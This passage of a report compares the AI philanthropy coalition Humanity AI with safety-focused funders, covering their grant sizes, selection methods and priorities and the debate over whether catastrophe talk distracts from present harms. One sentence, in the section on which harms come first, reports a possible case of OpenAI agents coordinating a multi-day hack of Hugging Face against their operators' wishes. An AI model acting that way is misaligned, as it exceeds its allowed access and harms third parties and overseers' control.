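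The foundations are also unelected. Their boards choose their own successors, their donors received tax breaks, and a community that dislikes their grants cannot vote them out. In *Just Giving* (2018), the political scientist Rob Reich described large foundations as an exercise of private power that fits awkwardly in a democracy. He defended them mainly as a way to pay for long-term experiments that governments and markets won't try.

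No prominent critic seems to have made this argument against Humanity AI, or to have publicly attacked it as too political or too hostile to industry. The closest example is from Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns a rival AI developer. He responded to Anthropic's fund by recommending "giving the shares directly to the public", an objection that would apply equally to a private foundation.

A critic could call the coalition partisan. It speaks openly of shifting power away from technology companies, and several of its grantees campaign for stricter regulation, which the Trump administration opposes. Concern about AI may be equally common in both parties, but they won't necessarily support the same remedies. On the other hand, the coalition funds the Council on Foreign Relations, a centrist institution, and Palfrey and Jawando both accept that companies will pursue profit.

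The coalition can fairly reply that foundations have much less power than the companies they want to check. An AI company can change its product overnight for hundreds of millions of users, while a foundation can only pay someone to make an argument that elected officials can ignore. The foundations also give up some of their influence by requiring that projects funded through the open call be community-led.

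But the funders still decide which groups speak for the public. Humanity AI wants AI companies to be open about their decisions, and it could start being more open itself by naming the members of its Steering Committee and listing the aligned grants that count toward the $500 million.

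## How its priorities differ from those of safety-focused funders

Safety-focused funders give mainly to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI, such as people losing control of it or terrorists using it to design a pandemic pathogen. They spend far more than Humanity AI is known to have granted, and most of their money goes to researchers and policy experts. The two groups disagree about which harms matter most and who should choose the projects. But there is little evidence that concern about one kind of harm reduces concern about the other, and several organizations now work on both.

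### The case for preventing catastrophe

Safety-focused funders start from the claim that AI may soon be powerful enough to do irreversible damage. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity work wrote in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that transformative AI could arrive within a few years and that the world is not ready. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Unlike a bad law on automated lending, which a legislature can repeal, extinction cannot be reversed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund quotes a statement that leading AI scientists and company heads signed in 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

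These funders also look for problems that few people work on, because an extra dollar should achieve more there. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) describes the field of extreme risks as still "underfunded".

The size and neglect of a problem can together make a very strong case for a grant. Suppose $10 million lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people by one in a million. On average that saves 8,000 lives at $1,250 each, which few charities could match. But nobody can measure such a small change in risk. If the true reduction is one in a billion, each life costs $1.25 million. The grant may also achieve nothing or make things worse.

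The claim that AI safety is neglected is weaker than it used to be. The estimates in *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest for grant-seekers and donors, add up to about $550 million from safety funders in 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting. Coefficient Giving now says its main constraint is staff time, not money, and thinks the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. A donor who favors neglected problems might therefore reconsider the harms Humanity AI works on, where the coalition's pledge is far smaller. But civil rights groups, unions and government agencies also work on those harms, often without counting it as AI work.

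### How much the safety-focused funders give

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest safety-focused funder. Formerly called Open Philanthropy, it gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about 70 percent of what Humanity AI's ten members pledged for five years. These figures cover technical research, security and bringing new people into the field. They may leave out policy grants, which would help explain the bulletin's higher estimate of $400 million for 2025.

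The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.3 million in recommended grants, of which $9.7 million depends on recipients raising matching donations. The fund expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026, including a few million each for climate change and animal welfare.

Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. It reported directing more than $50 million in 2025, though this covers all its work on catastrophic risks, including nuclear weapons. The bulletin projects $350 million for 2026, but that number comes from doubling six months' growth in a total on Longview's website, so it could be far off. The numbers for one part of Longview's work are firmer. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* reports that this fund paid $11.1 million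 to 18 organizations in its first nine months.

The Future of Life Institute is mainly an advocacy group. In 2024 it gave $7.3 million to charities, down from $9.2 million in 2023, and spent $8.6 million on its other programs, according to its *2024 FLI Audited Financials*.

| Funder | Main concern | Typical recipient | How it chooses | Geography | Money granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI | Companies deciding how AI affects work, schools, culture and democracy | Policy institutes and advocacy groups | Members pick; one open call for community-led projects | Mostly the United States | $18.1 million to known recipients since October 2025 |
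| Coefficient Giving | Catastrophe from transformative AI | Technical research organizations | Staff seek out projects and approve them quickly | International | $351 million committed in 2025; over $1 billion expected in 2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Human extinction and loss of control | Small research and policy nonprofits | Open applications, scored by panels for Tallinn | Charities in any country not considered adversarial to the US | $34.3 million recommended in 2025; $20–40 million expected in 2026 |
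| Longview Philanthropy | Catastrophic and existential risks | Policy and research groups | Staff recommend grants to donors or use its own funds | US and Europe, plus US–China dialogue | Over $50 million directed in 2025, all causes |
| Future of Life Institute | Extreme risks from powerful technologies | Researchers and advocacy groups | Calls for proposals and direct grants | International | $7.3 million in 2024 |

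Even if unannounced aligned grants have kept Humanity AI on schedule, it is giving about $100 million a year, roughly a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

### Which harms come first

Some of the people Humanity AI funds think AI's catastrophic risks are exaggerated. One is Timnit Gebru, who founded and runs DAIR, a grantee. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused AI executives of marketing faulty systems as "superintelligent" while lobbying to police themselves and avoid liability under existing laws. "What is actually happening is regulatory capture," she said, using the term for an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it.

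Gebru is right that executives have a commercial reason to make their products sound powerful. The funders Tallinn and Moskovitz were also early investors in Anthropic. But regulatory capture poorly describes what Tallinn wants. According to the bulletin, his priorities for restricting AI include liability laws, speed limits, veto committees and off-switches, all of which would cost AI companies money.

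Palfrey, Humanity AI's co-chair, is much closer to the safety-focused funders than Gebru is. On 12 September 2026, leaders of three of the largest AI companies seemed to agree that development of the most advanced systems should slow down. The next day, in *Holding up more voices in this big week*, Palfrey (2026) welcomed this but doubted that the companies would act on it. He described three proposals as "sound", all of which any of the safety-focused funders could have made: letting outsiders verify alignment (the methods that keep an AI system doing what people intend), putting guardrails on technical development, and international cooperation, perhaps through treaties.

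Palfrey wanted the public to listen to more people than Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He suggested several legal scholars and social scientists, as well as Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, another of the pool's grantees. None of the people he suggested is known mainly for technical work on alignment.

The coalition's grants are similarly mixed. MacArthur illustrates "security" with driverless cars and credit decisions, but it also funds AI Now's work on national security. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants, worth $450,000, for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading scientists from around the world discuss how to reduce AI's risks. A safety-focused funder could easily have made these grants, though Packard has not said whether it counts them toward Humanity AI.

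Better evidence could narrow this disagreement. If AI agents increasingly act against their operators' wishes outside the laboratory, catastrophe becomes more plausible. Coefficient Giving mentions what may be one such case, in which OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, over several days. Good counts of the people who lose jobs, loans or benefits because of AI would show how large the everyday harms are. Forecasters in both camps could also publish predictions for the next two years and see whose come true. However, data cannot settle how much weight a funder should give a small chance of losing everything against a certain but limited harm.

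### Technical research or political power

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million to Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving that is scaling up alignment research. That is almost nine times the total of the Humanity AI grants listed in the table. Coefficient Giving also recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that developers cannot trust. Humanity AI's known grants for technical work total $500,000.

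The case for research is that a law cannot make companies do something nobody knows how to do. If no reliable method exists for checking what a powerful AI system will do, a law requiring companies to check will produce paperwork but no reliable answer. The case for political power is that companies may have good methods and skip them because they are slow or expensive. Both could easily be true. The outside verification that Palfrey favors needs researchers to invent the tests and a government to require companies to take them.

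The safety-focused funders seem to accept this, since they spend on politics too. Coefficient Giving recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. Longview supports US policy advocacy and talks between the United States and China on AI and arms control. Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* lists support for "Unmasking AI", a project on the relationship between large technology companies and governments that would also fit Humanity AI's priorities. Humanity AI has taken up much less of the safety-focused funders' work.

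Researchers could find out which remedy is scarcer by recording how many AI companies adopt each of the grantees' published safety methods without legal pressure. If most companies adopt them quickly, money is probably better spent on more research, but if companies wait until a regulator or large customer insists, it is probably better spent on building political power.

### Experts or affected communities

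Coefficient Giving relies on its own staff, who usually find projects through their own research. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. This process can be very fast. Twelve days after first speaking with Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help him start an institute for mathematicians working on AI safety.

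The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes open applications and uses a more elaborate method, the S-Process:

1. An applicant requests a quick early payment, called a speculation grant, from one of a group of people whom Tallinn or the fund's advisors trust. Receiving one guarantees a place in the round.
2. Expert evaluators estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each organization. The first $100,000 might keep a small group alive, for example, while the fifth might add little.
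3. Tallinn makes similar estimates of how much money to entrust to each evaluator.
4. Software simulates many ways of dividing the money and recommends amounts.
5. Tallinn makes final adjustments.

Outsiders can see much of how the fund makes its decisions, though the process is hardly democratic, since the billionaire who finances the fund has the final say. In 2025 the fund named nine of its 12 evaluators and published how much each panel recommended for each listed recipient. Humanity AI advocates public participation, but it did neither for its May grants and has so far been less open about its choices.

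The fund also has a "Fairness Track" for work on how AI can "empower the disempowered". It had the same planned budget for 2025 as the "Freedom Track", but its three evaluators recommended $1.8 million, slightly less than planned, while the three on the Freedom Track recommended $14 million. The gap exaggerates the difference in priorities, since evaluators could support any application. Applicants who flagged their work for fairness, alone or together with freedom, received $14.3 million in total.

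Humanity AI's open call, with its "community-led" test, departs more sharply from expert selection. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a safety-focused competition of about the same size, closed two days later. It offered around $10 million to researchers, writers, builders and conveners who want to help countries other than the United States and China make AI safer. Applicants needed an idea about geopolitics rather than the community-led work that Humanity AI requires.

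The better method probably depends on the harm. Warehouse workers know more than a visiting expert about how an automated scheduling system affects their day, but they can't judge whether a model could help someone build a virus. The people with most to lose from extinction also include future generations, whom no funder can consult. However, the experts who make safety grants belong to a small field where many people know one another, so they may share the same blind spots.

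Funders could test whether experts or affected people choose better grants. They could have a panel of each rank the same applications independently, fund some of each panel's top choices, and compare the results after three years. This would work well for projects on schools or workplaces but badly for projects to prevent rare catastrophes, because three years without a catastrophe would be likely whether or not the grants helped.

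### Whether one kind of harm crowds out the other

Many critics argue that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) wrote that debating whether AI will bring apocalypse or redemption encourages people to ignore data centers and AI weapons while executives grow rich.

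The best test of this claim concerns public opinion. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI threatening humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines as The New York Times would write them. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were, and how serious they would be.

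The headlines about existential risk raised concern about it. On a five-point scale, they increased ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. Ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the latter increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Regardless of what they had read, participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, immediate harms than existential ones.

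In the second experiment, however, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this drop just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The third experiment, with more people, found a 0.11-point increase, which could easily be due to chance. The drop in the second experiment was therefore probably a fluke.

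*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concluded from this study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That conclusion is too strong, because Hoes and Gilardi measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines. Foundations have limited money and legislatures have limited time, so work on one AI risk can still take resources from another, even if people worry about both.

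Safety campaigners may win more support by talking about the same near-term harms as Humanity AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that the public becomes more concerned when it hears about harms to jobs, relationships and mental health, while warnings of extinction have not led to lasting mobilization.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute lists among its projects, calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, avoiding concentrated power and holding AI companies accountable. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, as well as safety groups such as ControlAI and Pause AI. None of Humanity AI's 17 known grantees is among the 42 organizations whose logos appear at the top of the declaration's website.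 Their absence may reveal little about their views, since think tanks like Brookings rarely sign such statements as institutions.

Omidyar Network, Humanity AI's other co-chair, has allied with safety advocates more formally. It sits with the Future of Life Institute on the five-member steering committee of the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which launched in September 2026. The coalition has more than 50 member organizations and plans to coordinate policy work and public campaigns.

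Humanity AI and safety-focused funders also both support journalism, where coverage of one group's concerns could crowd out coverage of the other's because newsrooms have few reporters to spare. Humanity AI's pool and MacArthur both fund the Pulitzer Center's work on AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $783,000 in 2025 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which is close to the safety movement. Tarbell plans to spend $10 million on AI coverage by the end of 2027, according to *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026). Researchers could compare what newsrooms publish before and after they receive such grants to see whether stories about catastrophe replace stories about workplaces and schools or add to them.

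The same approach would work for philanthropy, by checking whether foundations that take up AI safety then cut their grants for civil rights or labor. If they do, the critics have a point about money even if they are wrong about public opinion. The totals so far give them little support, since Humanity AI announced its pledge in the same year that Coefficient Giving doubled its spending on safety. But individual donors could have switched causes without it showing in the totals, so the test would have to track each foundation's grants over several years.
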